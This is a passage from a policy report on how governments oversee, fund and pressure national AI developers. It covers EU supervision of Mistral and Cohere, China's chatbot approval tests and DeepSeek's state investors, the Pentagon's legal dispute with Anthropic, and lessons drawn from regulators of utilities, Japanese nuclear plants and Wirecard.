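European law gives Cohere an outside overseer too. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act's rules apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The AI Office can therefore question Cohere even without a Berlin headquarters, but the merger would make it harder for Cohere to leave Europe to avoid those questions.

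| | Mistral | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Bpifrance, Luxembourg and the Scaleup Europe Fund | Possible investment by a consortium with Canadian government backing |
| Main government customers | French ministries and armed forces | German government, once the merger is complete |
| Outside overseer | EU AI Office | EU AI Office, for models on the EU market |
| Highest fine at recent revenue | About €26 million | €15 million |
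| What a European withdrawal order would miss | Copies that people have already downloaded | Use in Canada and other countries outside the EU |

The fine would hurt Cohere more. Its annual recurring revenue was $240 million when it announced the merger, and 3 per cent of that is only about $7 million, so the €15 million alternative would apply. That is around 7 per cent of its revenue.

European supervision might help Canadians most by providing information. If the AI Office found a serious fault in a Cohere model and published the finding, a Canadian minister would have to explain why the model remained acceptable at home. Christoph hopes that regulators elsewhere will build on what the Office learns. But the Office would have to share its findings, and a company that hands over source code will want most of them kept confidential.

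Defence work is harder for outsiders to oversee. The Act's duties for these models begin when a provider places one on the market, which may never happen with a system that Mistral develops with AMIAD solely for the French forces. In a comparable project, Cohere has agreed with the Swedish arms maker Saab to develop AI for a surveillance aircraft. The people who can inspect such systems mostly work for the company that builds them or the armed forces that want them.

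The AI Office may be unable to stop a government from using even an ordinary commercial model once the government runs it on its own computers, because the Office's orders go to the provider. If the Office told Mistral to withdraw Large 4, the company would have to comply, but a French ministry that had already downloaded the model could probably keep using it. The decision to stop would then rest with the French government, which had wanted a national model.

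## Comparison cases: China and the United States, which have several developers

China and the United States each have several frontier developers, so either government can drop one and still have a domestic model. Comparing them with countries that have a sole developer helps show which problems come from having only one. If a problem in Russia or Saudi Arabia also appears in China, having only one developer probably isn't the cause. The comparison is rough because China and the United States are far richer than most countries with a sole developer, and their courts differ greatly from each other.

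### What a Chinese chatbot needs before release

A company in China needs official acceptance before it can offer a chatbot to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, impose this requirement on services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that uses a model only internally or for research does not have to apply.

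1. The company checks its training data and tests the model's answers against a government standard.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, with its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials question the model themselves and pass the file to the national office, which also reviews it.
4. If the national office accepts the service, it issues a registration number and adds the service to a public list.

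A technical document of February 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, required the company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. On a sample of 1,000 of them, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of a separate set of permissible questions, which included some about China's history and political system. A developer therefore could not pass by making its chatbot refuse all questions about politics.

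This is more precise than anything Russia has published for its values test. It also includes the power to stop a release, which Canada's AI minister, for example, does not have. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so it could reject one without depriving the public of chatbots. Having many developers probably makes this kind of oversight easier.

Having several developers does much less for public alignment. The first group of risks on China's list concerns "core socialist values", and every company must meet the same requirement. A user who gets an evasive answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests from Alibaba's chatbot will not get a franker one by switching to DeepSeek's, and researchers have measured censorship in models from several Chinese developers. State power causes this censorship, so adding developers under the same rule would not change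 it.

The tests also leave a gap in safety, because none of the five groups of risks deals directly with a model's ability to help someone break into a computer network. The rules apply to services, but Moonshot published Kimi K3 as weights that anyone could run without a registered chatbot.

A company that fails can ask the authorities to reconsider or, in principle, sue. It will usually change the model and apply again instead, because it will need the same officials' approval for its next product. Users have no comparable way to object that a registered chatbot is hiding something from them.

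### What the state bought in DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside capital until 2026. Its first round closed in June and raised just over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology outlet The Information, describes the terms as unusual. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. Tencent, CATL and the other commercial investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They received no votes in DeepSeek and cannot sell for five years.

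The one exception was the national AI industry investment fund, which paid 1 billion yuan for shares held directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up period.

The round valued DeepSeek at about 338 billion yuan, so the fund bought roughly 0.3 per cent of the company (1 ÷ 338). If its votes match its shares, it cannot remove Liang, block a decision or force a vote on withdrawing a model. Its financial interest is also far below the 15 per cent that mattered in the worked example.

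With a 0.3 per cent stake, the fund can read the minutes of DeepSeek's shareholders' meetings and ask to inspect its accounts, because Chinese company law gives these rights to even very small shareholders in a limited company. Officials could learn from these records how much DeepSeek spends and on what, but probably not what its engineers found when they tested a model. Unlike the others, the fund can also sell whenever it likes.

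A contract can give a small shareholder more power than its stake alone would. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received a board seat. The reported DeepSeek terms include no board seat, but the parties have not published the contract.

State investors bought much more in the second round, which DeepSeek completed in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. The figures in the table come from 陈; 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*; and 毕 (2026), *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*.

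| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (autumn 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company afterwards | About 338 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Share of the money from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Paid by the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

State investors therefore supplied about 28.5 billion yuan in the second round for 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek. Including the fund's earlier shares, their total stake is a little under 5 per cent.

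Most of that 5 per cent seems to have no vote. China Mobile, China Telecom and the investment arm of CITIC Securities all appear as partners in a second partnership, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. The company that runs this partnership is 99 per cent Liang's. The national fund may again be the exception. Tencent's 10 billion yuan made up 9.5653 per cent of the partnership, which implies a total of about 104.5 billion. That is 1 billion less than the whole round, exactly the amount the fund is said to have paid, so it probably bought its shares directly a second time. (Both totals are rounded, so this is only suggestive.)

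Liang seems to have had more bargaining power in these negotiations. 杨 reports that investors who asked for better terms were mostly told there was nothing to discuss, and that at least one state funder did not invest because its rules prohibited investing through such a structure. State-owned companies thus accepted a private founder's conditions, which is hard to imagine at Humain.

The government can still exert control over DeepSeek, mainly through approvals that do not depend on owning shares. The Cyberspace Administration decides whether DeepSeek's chatbot may serve the public. 刘 relays market reports that the company is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027, and the securities regulator would have to approve the listing. Delaying one of these approvals would give an official more leverage over Liang than voting 0.3 per cent of the shares.

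Liang can contest what the fund does as a shareholder by outvoting it, but the commercial investors can't because they have no votes. Informal pressure from a ministry would be much harder for anyone to contest, and outsiders might never hear of it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government clashed with one of the country's leading developers over the developer's limits on military use. Most of the facts below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats them as undisputed.

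Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person making the decision. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

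The dispute then developed as follows.

1. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
2. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.
3. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.
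4. On 26 February, Amodei refused in public. He wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably.
5. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

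At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the supply chain label and with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. The judge later pointed out that the label treats a company as dangerous while the Act treats it as indispensable. A government can comfortably apply the label only if it can buy elsewhere. Hegseth thought the Pentagon could, and told Anthropic that it had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns.

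He was at least partly right. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and the company tightened the text a few days later after public criticism. So the Pentagon may have obtained a supplier with somewhat similar limits, but OpenAI tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted its own to apply even where the law allowed more.

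Some employees of rival companies supported Anthropic, even though the dispute was an opportunity for their employers. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief on Anthropic's side from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations also filed in support of Anthropic. Their members sell to the government too and could one day face the same treatment.

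Replacing Anthropic was still harder than Hegseth's remark suggested. The Pentagon required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while the department removed the model from its systems. It also kept negotiating after the ban, and one official wrote that the two sides were "very close". By August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. A government can replace a developer more easily when there are several, but it may still want to work with the best one.

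### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the constitutional protection of free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that it had not given the company a proper chance to respond first. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic kept hidden access to models it had delivered. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose any supplier it likes, but she objected to the measures that went beyond that choice, such as the order to contractors.

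In Washington, a three-judge appeals panel voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the label under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

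The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, makes a more general version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight a war, and that a supplier able to withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

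This argument deserves weight, because if a company could veto a military operation, voters could not remove the person who made that decision. It is less persuasive as a defence of what the Pentagon did. Ending the contract would have removed the risk, and Anthropic had offered to help the military move to another supplier. Banning contractors from using Claude for civilian work does not help soldiers in the field.

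On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

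In April, the same Washington court had refused to suspend the label while the case continued. The judges compared the needs of a military at war with the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The harm was contained partly because other companies could supply the Pentagon and everyone else. If Anthropic had been the only American developer, the same order would have threatened the country's whole AI industry, and the judges might have weighed the harm differently.

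### The June 2026 export directive

In June, a different department, Commerce, also acted against Anthropic. Its licensing order led the company to withdraw two models worldwide and kept the more widely used one from international customers for 19 days.

The order shows how quickly a state can stop a model that runs on its developer's servers. It didn't require a board meeting or a court's approval. The European AI Office would probably have taken much longer to act.

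The export order was also harder to contest than the Pentagon's label. American companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary decisions, and Lin relied on that law in several of her findings against the Pentagon. But Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution, but not just that it is unreasonable. The Commerce Department had published no criteria, so Anthropic would have had little to measure the decision against. A hospital in Germany that lost access had no legal route and could only ask its government to complain.

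Other American developers kept serving their customers in the meantime. Someone who had used Anthropic's models to write software could switch to OpenAI's or Google's within a day, though perhaps with worse results. This must have made the order easier to give. If the Canadian government cut off Cohere's foreign customers, it would close the export market of the country's only developer, and its own minister would have to explain why.

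The order also strengthens the case for having a domestic developer, even if there is only one. A government that depended on Anthropic's models in June 2026 learned that an official in Washington could cut off its access overnight, which makes Mistral a more attractive supplier.

### Government stakes in American developers

The American government has begun to buy shares in technology companies. In August 2025, it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. Talks about similar stakes in AI companies followed in 2026, and OpenAI reportedly raised the idea of a government holding of 5 per cent. Chinese state investors now own a similar share of DeepSeek.

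With a rival in place, a 5 per cent stake raised the cost of a halt in the worked example only from 20 to 30. The increase would be smaller still if the state owned 5 per cent of every developer and four-fifths of a halted company's value moved to its rivals with the customers. The state would lose 10 on one holding and gain 8 on the others, so the cost of a halt would rise from 20 to 22. A state that owns a small share of every developer has almost no financial reason to protect any one of them. But it would have a reason to protect the industry as a whole, for instance against a safety rule that slowed every developer at once.

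A sole developer makes this kind of spreading impossible. Whatever the state invests in domestic AI models, it invests in one company.

The American proposals are weaker on who could object. Congress could forbid a stake or attach conditions to it, OpenAI's other shareholders could resist giving up part of their holdings, and a competitor that lost a contract to a partly state-owned company could protest the award. None of them represents users who might want the government to investigate the company, and an agency with a financial interest in OpenAI would not have to announce a decision not to investigate.

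### Federal purchasing rules on "neutrality"

The United States also has a rule about what models say, though it is much narrower than China's. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model should be "truth-seeking", meaning it gives priority to accuracy and admits uncertainty. It should also be ideologically neutral, so its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. If an agency ends a contract because the model breaks these rules, the supplier may have to pay for the model's removal.

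In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. Suppliers can show compliance largely through documents, such as their instructions to the model and their own test results, and do not have to hand over the model's weights.

Most people would like a model that is accurate and non-partisan, but the outcome depends on who decides what counts as partisan. Suppose a civil servant asks whether women in a profession earn less than men for the same work, and the model summarises research that finds a gap. One official might call the answer accurate and another might call it ideological, so the supplier's contract depends on which official reads it. Trump called Anthropic a "woke company" when he banned its products over its restrictions on military use, so suppliers have some reason to fear that officials will apply the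 word broadly.

The demand covers only what the government buys, so an American developer can still sell the public whatever model it likes, which a Chinese company cannot. But training is expensive, and a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to adjust the one model it sells to everyone rather than maintain two. The public would then get the government's version even though no one had required it.

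A developer that objects can decline to sell to the government, protest the loss of a contract, or bring a free-speech case like Anthropic's. Declining is expensive because a rival will probably make the sale instead, so competition puts pressure on the developer even if the government makes no threats.

### Who could object

| State decision | Who could contest it, and how | Position so far |
|---|---|---|
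| China refuses to register a chatbot | The company, by asking for reconsideration or suing | Companies usually adapt and reapply |
| China's national fund takes voting shares in DeepSeek | Liang, by outvoting it | The fund holds well under 1% |
| The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | Anthropic, in two federal courts | One win, one loss, and a request for a rehearing |
| The Commerce Department requires an export licence | Anthropic, mainly on constitutional grounds | The more widely used model returned on 1 July |
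| The US government takes a stake in a developer | Congress, shareholders and perhaps competitors | Under discussion for AI companies |
| US agencies buy only "neutral" models | Suppliers, through contract protests or free-speech cases | In force |

Nearly all the parties in the middle column are companies or investors. Users are not listed anywhere, although several of these decisions affect the answers they get from a model. The same is true in countries with one developer.

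### What rivals change

A government loses less by halting a dangerous model when the developer has rivals, but the dispute with Anthropic shows that it also loses less by excluding a company for any other reason. In the worked example, a government with a rival in place loses only 20 from a halt, so it would halt even a safe model if it valued obedience, or making a public example of the developer, at more than 20. The Pentagon had rivals available when it acted against Anthropic, which wanted to keep two safeguards.

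When a government depends on a sole developer, that developer is hard to discipline, and if it is private, it should also be harder to coerce. If the French defence ministry demanded that Mistral remove a limit on autonomous weapons, and Mistral refused, the ministry could not turn to another French company the same day. It would have to back down, use a foreign model or find another form of pressure.

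That protection is weaker than it sounds, because a state has other forms of pressure. It can compel supply by law, as Hegseth threatened to do, and that threat is more believable against an indispensable company. It can also own the company. The Russian government holds a majority of Sberbank's votes, so it does not need to threaten the bank with exclusion. The protection therefore applies mainly to private companies in countries where the law limits compulsion, which describes Mistral and Cohere much better than Humain.

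A sole developer can use its strength to defend bad decisions as well as good ones. Mistral, for example, could resist a demand to remove a safeguard or to add one.

One dispute cannot prove much of this. Hegseth might have acted the same way with fewer suppliers, since he was also angry about Anthropic's public criticism, and a different defence secretary might have renegotiated quietly. The Chinese evidence is even weaker, because a company that gives in to pressure there has no reason to tell anyone. It is safer to conclude that Anthropic could fight back because judges were willing to hear its case, which did not depend on its having rivals. A sole developer in a country with independent courts would have the same remedy, which a Chinese company has much less access to even if it has a dozen competitors.

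### South Korea's contest

South Korea deliberately tried to get the benefits of rivalry between developers. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to build national foundation models, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. The state offered them computing power, data and help with hiring, and set a target of 95 per cent of the world's leading models' performance. The ministry planned to assess the teams about every six months, dropping the weakest until two remained.

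Two teams were eliminated in the first assessment, in January 2026. NC AI scored too low. Naver, the country's largest internet company and many observers' favourite, lost its place because part of its model used trained parameters from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained from scratch. Naver accepted the decision and declined to compete for a vacant place. In February, the ministry gave that place to a smaller company, Motif Technologies, bringing the contest to four teams.

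A government whose only developer was Naver could hardly have done this. It would have had to abandon its national model or decide that a few borrowed parameters did not matter. Russia's commission may soon face a similar choice, because Russian law requires a model that is Russian at every stage, and very few Russian models qualify.

The contest also led to scrutiny that no official had ordered. Shortly before the January decision, the head of Sionic AI, a Korean start-up outside the contest, publicly accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by China's Z.ai. Within days, Upstage showed its training records to outside experts at an open session, and the accuser apologised for how he had raised the matter. The accusation did not hold up, but it came from a domestic competitor with the skill to compare two models' parameters and a commercial reason to do so, and a sole developer has no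 such competitor.

South Korea could run this contest partly because LG and SK are huge industrial groups that also spend their own money on AI. Canada or Saudi Arabia would have trouble finding five credible entrants. The contest has also rewarded performance and Korean origin much more visibly than safety, so a team could win with an excellent, entirely Korean-made model that would help a stranger break into a hospital's network. Each round also brings the country closer to having a sole developer, which it set out to avoid. With two finalists, the ministry could still drop one, but it would then have no other
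developer to turn to.

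## Studies and inquiries from older industries

Frontier AI developers are too few and too new for a statistical comparison of state-owned and private ones. Power stations, waterworks and telephone companies have existed under both kinds of ownership for decades, and regulators hold records on thousands of them. Researchers have used these records to test whether regulators are more lenient with publicly owned facilities, as the theory predicts. After a few disastrous failures of supervision, inquiries and courts have also published evidence about decisions made in private, which is mostly missing for AI companies.

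### Public and private polluters in the United States

In the United States, a town's power plant has to meet the same air pollution limits as a private company's. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) used such shared rules to compare government-owned and private facilities. It covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

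Konisky and Teodoro expected public facilities to break the rules more often than private ones. A private company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager needs politicians to approve higher charges or a bigger budget. Regulators also have less leverage over a public body, because they won't close a town's only waterworks. A public body may also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court cases over its Tellico Dam, and Congress then exempted the dam from the law.

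The results fit these expectations. The comparison allows for each facility's size, its past record, and the income and poverty of the surrounding area.

| Violation | How common it was | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the clean air rules | 11% of plants and hospitals in a year | 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach, usually of a pollution limit | 5% of plants and hospitals in a year | 20% more likely |
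| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 0.15 per utility in a year | 14% more |
| Failure to test the water or report the results | 0.69 per utility in a year | 29% more |

The differences are small in absolute terms. A 20 per cent increase on a rate of 5 per cent means one more offender in every hundred facilities.

Public power plants and hospitals that broke the clean air rules were about 20 per cent less likely to be fined than private ones that did so. The two groups were about equally likely to face punitive measures of any kind, including warnings. Public water utilities were about three percentage points less likely to face formal action, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance 18 times in 100 even if ownership made no difference. The evidence that public facilities break more rules is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less.

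Ownership may not have caused either difference. Public utilities often serve places that private companies avoid, and the researchers had only a crude measure of each water system's age. When they widened the clean air comparison to every large source of pollution, from incinerators to smelters, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded in an earlier study of drinking water that ownership made little difference, but Konisky and Teodoro argue that the study's actual results are close to their own.

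Local governments owned most of the public power plants and water utilities, while federal and state agencies regulated them. The regulators therefore rarely owned what they inspected, and if they were lenient, their reasons were probably political rather than financial. A Russian ministry judging Sberbank's model would have both political and financial reasons to be lenient.

The largest gap in the table is in failures to test and report. If state-owned AI developers behaved similarly, their supervisors would often get late or incomplete information and would have trouble telling how many other problems existed.

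### Telephone charges in the European Union

A new telephone company has to pay the incumbent, usually the former state monopoly, to connect calls to the incumbent's customers. A high charge makes it harder for the new company to compete, and a government that owns the incumbent profits from the charge.

In 2006, Edwards and Waverman published a study of these charges from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries then in the EU. They had 101 observations, one for nearly every country in each year. They gave each regulator up to 12 points for rules that protect it from the government, such as fixed terms of office, a role for parliament in appointments, and adequate staff. The average score was about 6.5.

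In their preferred estimate, a fully state-owned incumbent could charge more than a fully private one by this amount, in euro cents per minute:

extra charge = 2.618 − 0.344 × independence score

At the average independence score, the extra charge is about 0.38 cents, more than a third of the average total charge of 1.07 cents. With one more point of independence, it almost disappears. A simpler statistical method gives an extra charge of 0.46 cents and suggests that removing it would take roughly two more points. When the state had sold all its shares, a more independent regulator made no detectable difference to the charge.

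Edwards and Waverman's study is the most direct evidence that separating the owner from the regulator works, but it covers only 15 countries, whose rules changed slowly. Countries that give their regulator more independence may also differ in other ways that affect prices. Edwards and Waverman tried to correct for this, but they built the correction from the independence scores themselves, so it probably did not fully solve the problem.

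Written rules are also an imperfect guide to how a regulator behaves. The United Kingdom had a middling score, although most experts considered its telephone regulator the best example of independence in the EU. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write stricter rules to reassure investors. A country that copied every rule on their list could therefore still have a regulator that takes instructions from the minister.

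One of the 12 points went to regulators funded by industry fees instead of the government's budget. In a market with one developer, all of those fees would come from the company being supervised.

Edwards and Waverman also repeat the economist Michael Beesley's remark that "privatization is the enemy of liberalization". A government that plans to sell its shares wants a high price, so it has a reason to hold back competition until after the sale. The Saudi government may face a similar temptation while Humain prepares its share listing.

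### Later work on ownership and independence

Economists then studied investment, because a company may not build a power station if it fears that a future government will force its prices down. *Regulatory Independence and Political Interference* (Cambini and Rondi, 2010) examined the investment and debt of 92 EU utilities, taking account of how independent the regulator was, how much of the company the state owned, and whether the government favoured companies or consumers.

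The later evidence is mixed. Among listed European utilities between 1994 and 2004, companies with an independent regulator invested more, while state ownership made no significant difference to investment. In Australia, state-owned electricity distributors have charged more than private ones, as the telephone study would suggest. But across the network industries of the same 15 EU countries, the quality of a regulator's formal rules mostly has not correlated with how well the market later performed.

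None of these studies measures safety. An independent regulator that encourages investment is useful to an electricity company, but it could encourage an AI developer to build faster without making its models any safer.

### Chinese coal mines

China's state-owned coal mines had a better safety record than their private competitors. In official figures from the mid-2000s, the large state mines had about one death per million tonnes of coal, while the small township mines, many of them privately owned, had more than five. The true gap may have been wider, since the owner of a small, remote mine could hide a death more easily.

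Size probably explains much of the difference. The state mines had better ventilation, more machinery and trained engineers, while a small mine might close within a few years and had little reason to invest in these. The figures show that an owner with money and a long future can run safer mines even under lenient supervision, which supports part of the case for state ownership of AI developers. They don't show that state ownership alone would have made a private mine safer.

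In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) found that workers at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries died at two to three times the usual rate if the company's senior executives had previously held high government posts. In years without a fatal accident, inspectors reported fewer serious violations at these companies than at others, but the difference disappeared after a fatal accident. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety officials had to meet safety targets to be promoted.

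So officials seem to have overlooked problems at well-connected companies until somebody died. An AI overseer who waits for proof of harm could make the same mistake. The promotion rule suggests a partial remedy, but it might also tempt officials to hide deaths.

### Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was a private company when a tsunami struck its Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power.

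In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that the nuclear regulator and the power companies both wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits, so they repeatedly weakened or postponed rules that might have forced a reactor to shut down. An industry federation did much of the lobbying. *Creating the “shape of this country”* (Suzuki, 2026) quotes the commission's verdict that this was "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". The companies also had more technical knowledge than the regulator, so officials found it hard to contradict them.

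Some of TEPCO's engineers had seen the danger. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, reconstructs what happened to their warnings.

1. In 2006, the regulator asked every power company to check its plants against new earthquake rules, which also covered tsunamis.
2. In spring 2008, a firm working for TEPCO used a government assessment of earthquake risk to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. The plant stood 10 metres above the sea. The engineers began to plan a seawall.
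3. On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask a society of civil engineers for more research and to keep the old assumption in the meantime. A manager in the engineers' group saw this as "buying time".
4. In 2009, the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on tsunami defences, and the company rejected this too.

TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

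Prosecutors discovered the details of these decisions in 2012 and 2013, but the public learned them only when the engineers testified in court from 2017 onwards. Okuyama points out that the accident reports omit them. Even inquiries into a national disaster missed these important details, and AI companies have faced no inquiry as thorough.

The state did not own TEPCO in 2008, so state ownership cannot explain the failure. The Japanese government wanted nuclear power and left private companies to produce it, much as the French government wants a national AI model and leaves Mistral to build it. According to Okuyama, an earlier inquiry found that this arrangement let the power companies excuse themselves by saying they had followed the government's standards.

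### The regulator that followed

The 10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) records that Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, separate from the department that promotes nuclear power. Shortly before that, the government had become the majority owner of a nuclear company, TEPCO, to keep it in business after the accident.

In April 2021, the new regulator barred TEPCO from moving fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. The plant could not restart under this order, which the regulator lifted only in December 2023. A regulator can therefore stop a company that its own government owns, even when the government wants the plant running. Japan had other ways to produce electricity, which helped. A country whose hospitals all relied on one AI model would find a halt of more than two years much harder to bear.

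Suzuki thinks the new regulator became so anxious to prove its independence that it isolated itself. He compares its approach to homework, in which the regulator sets the tasks and a company that completes them counts as safe. Executives told the inquiry that neither the company nor the regulator saw a need to do more once the company had met the requirements. Under this approach, the regulator also has to think of every danger itself.

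The first chairman of Japan's nuclear regulator, Shunichi Tanaka, defended holding all discussions with companies in public, because then they "couldn't say anything peculiar". Suzuki objects that a company the public distrusts will not ask for even a sensible rule change in public. He would rather have the regulator set a goal, let each company propose how to reach it, and talk with companies the way Japan's financial regulator does.

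China's chatbot test also gives companies a fixed list of risks to check, and the list leaves out help with computer break-ins. But a regulator that instead talks privately with companies about their own safety plans may become too close to them, which was the original problem. Publishing minutes after each meeting might be a reasonable compromise.

### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

A scandal in 2026 tested the new regulator's access to information. Chubu Electric had applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where a very large earthquake is likely. To pass the review, the company had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience.

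Chubu told the regulator that it had calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chosen the one closest to the average, but employees had first picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

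The falsification had begun by about 2012, before Chubu applied for the review. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that employees raised concerns in 2019 and 2021 and that senior managers dismissed them. The regulator suspended its review in December 2025, after an investigation prompted by a tip from a whistleblower whose identity is not public. Chubu's president and chairman resigned in September 2026. Neither had a direct link to the falsification, but according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), the committee found that top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application. Chubu submitted an improvement plan on 26 November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

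The regulator was independent enough to stop the review, but for more than a decade it had been judging calculations the company selected. Its independence did not give it access to the others, and it might never have known about them without the whistleblower.

### Wirecard and the German financial regulator

Wirecard, a privately owned payments company based near Munich, was the sort of technology success Germany had wanted for years. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in accounts in the Philippines probably did not exist.

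In 2018, Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, found signs of fraud after colleagues told him about suspicious contracts, and he started an internal investigation with an outside law firm. Executives in Germany took over the investigation, and Gill left under pressure that September. His mother then contacted journalists, and he gave documents to the Financial Times, which began publishing its findings on 30 January 2019.

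Singapore's police searched Wirecard's offices there on 8 February 2019. Ten days later, the German financial regulator, BaFin, banned investors from making new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. These investors, called short sellers, borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply, so they profit from discovering that a company is worth less than it seems. In April, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two Financial Times journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma, on suspicion of market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

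BaFin made its decision because Wirecard's share price had fallen sharply and prosecutors in Munich had passed on a warning that short sellers were planning another attack. Short sellers do sometimes spread false rumours. BaFin also asked a private body that checked company accounts, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, to examine Wirecard. But the panel had few staff and no power to search offices, and it had not finished when the company failed 16 months later.

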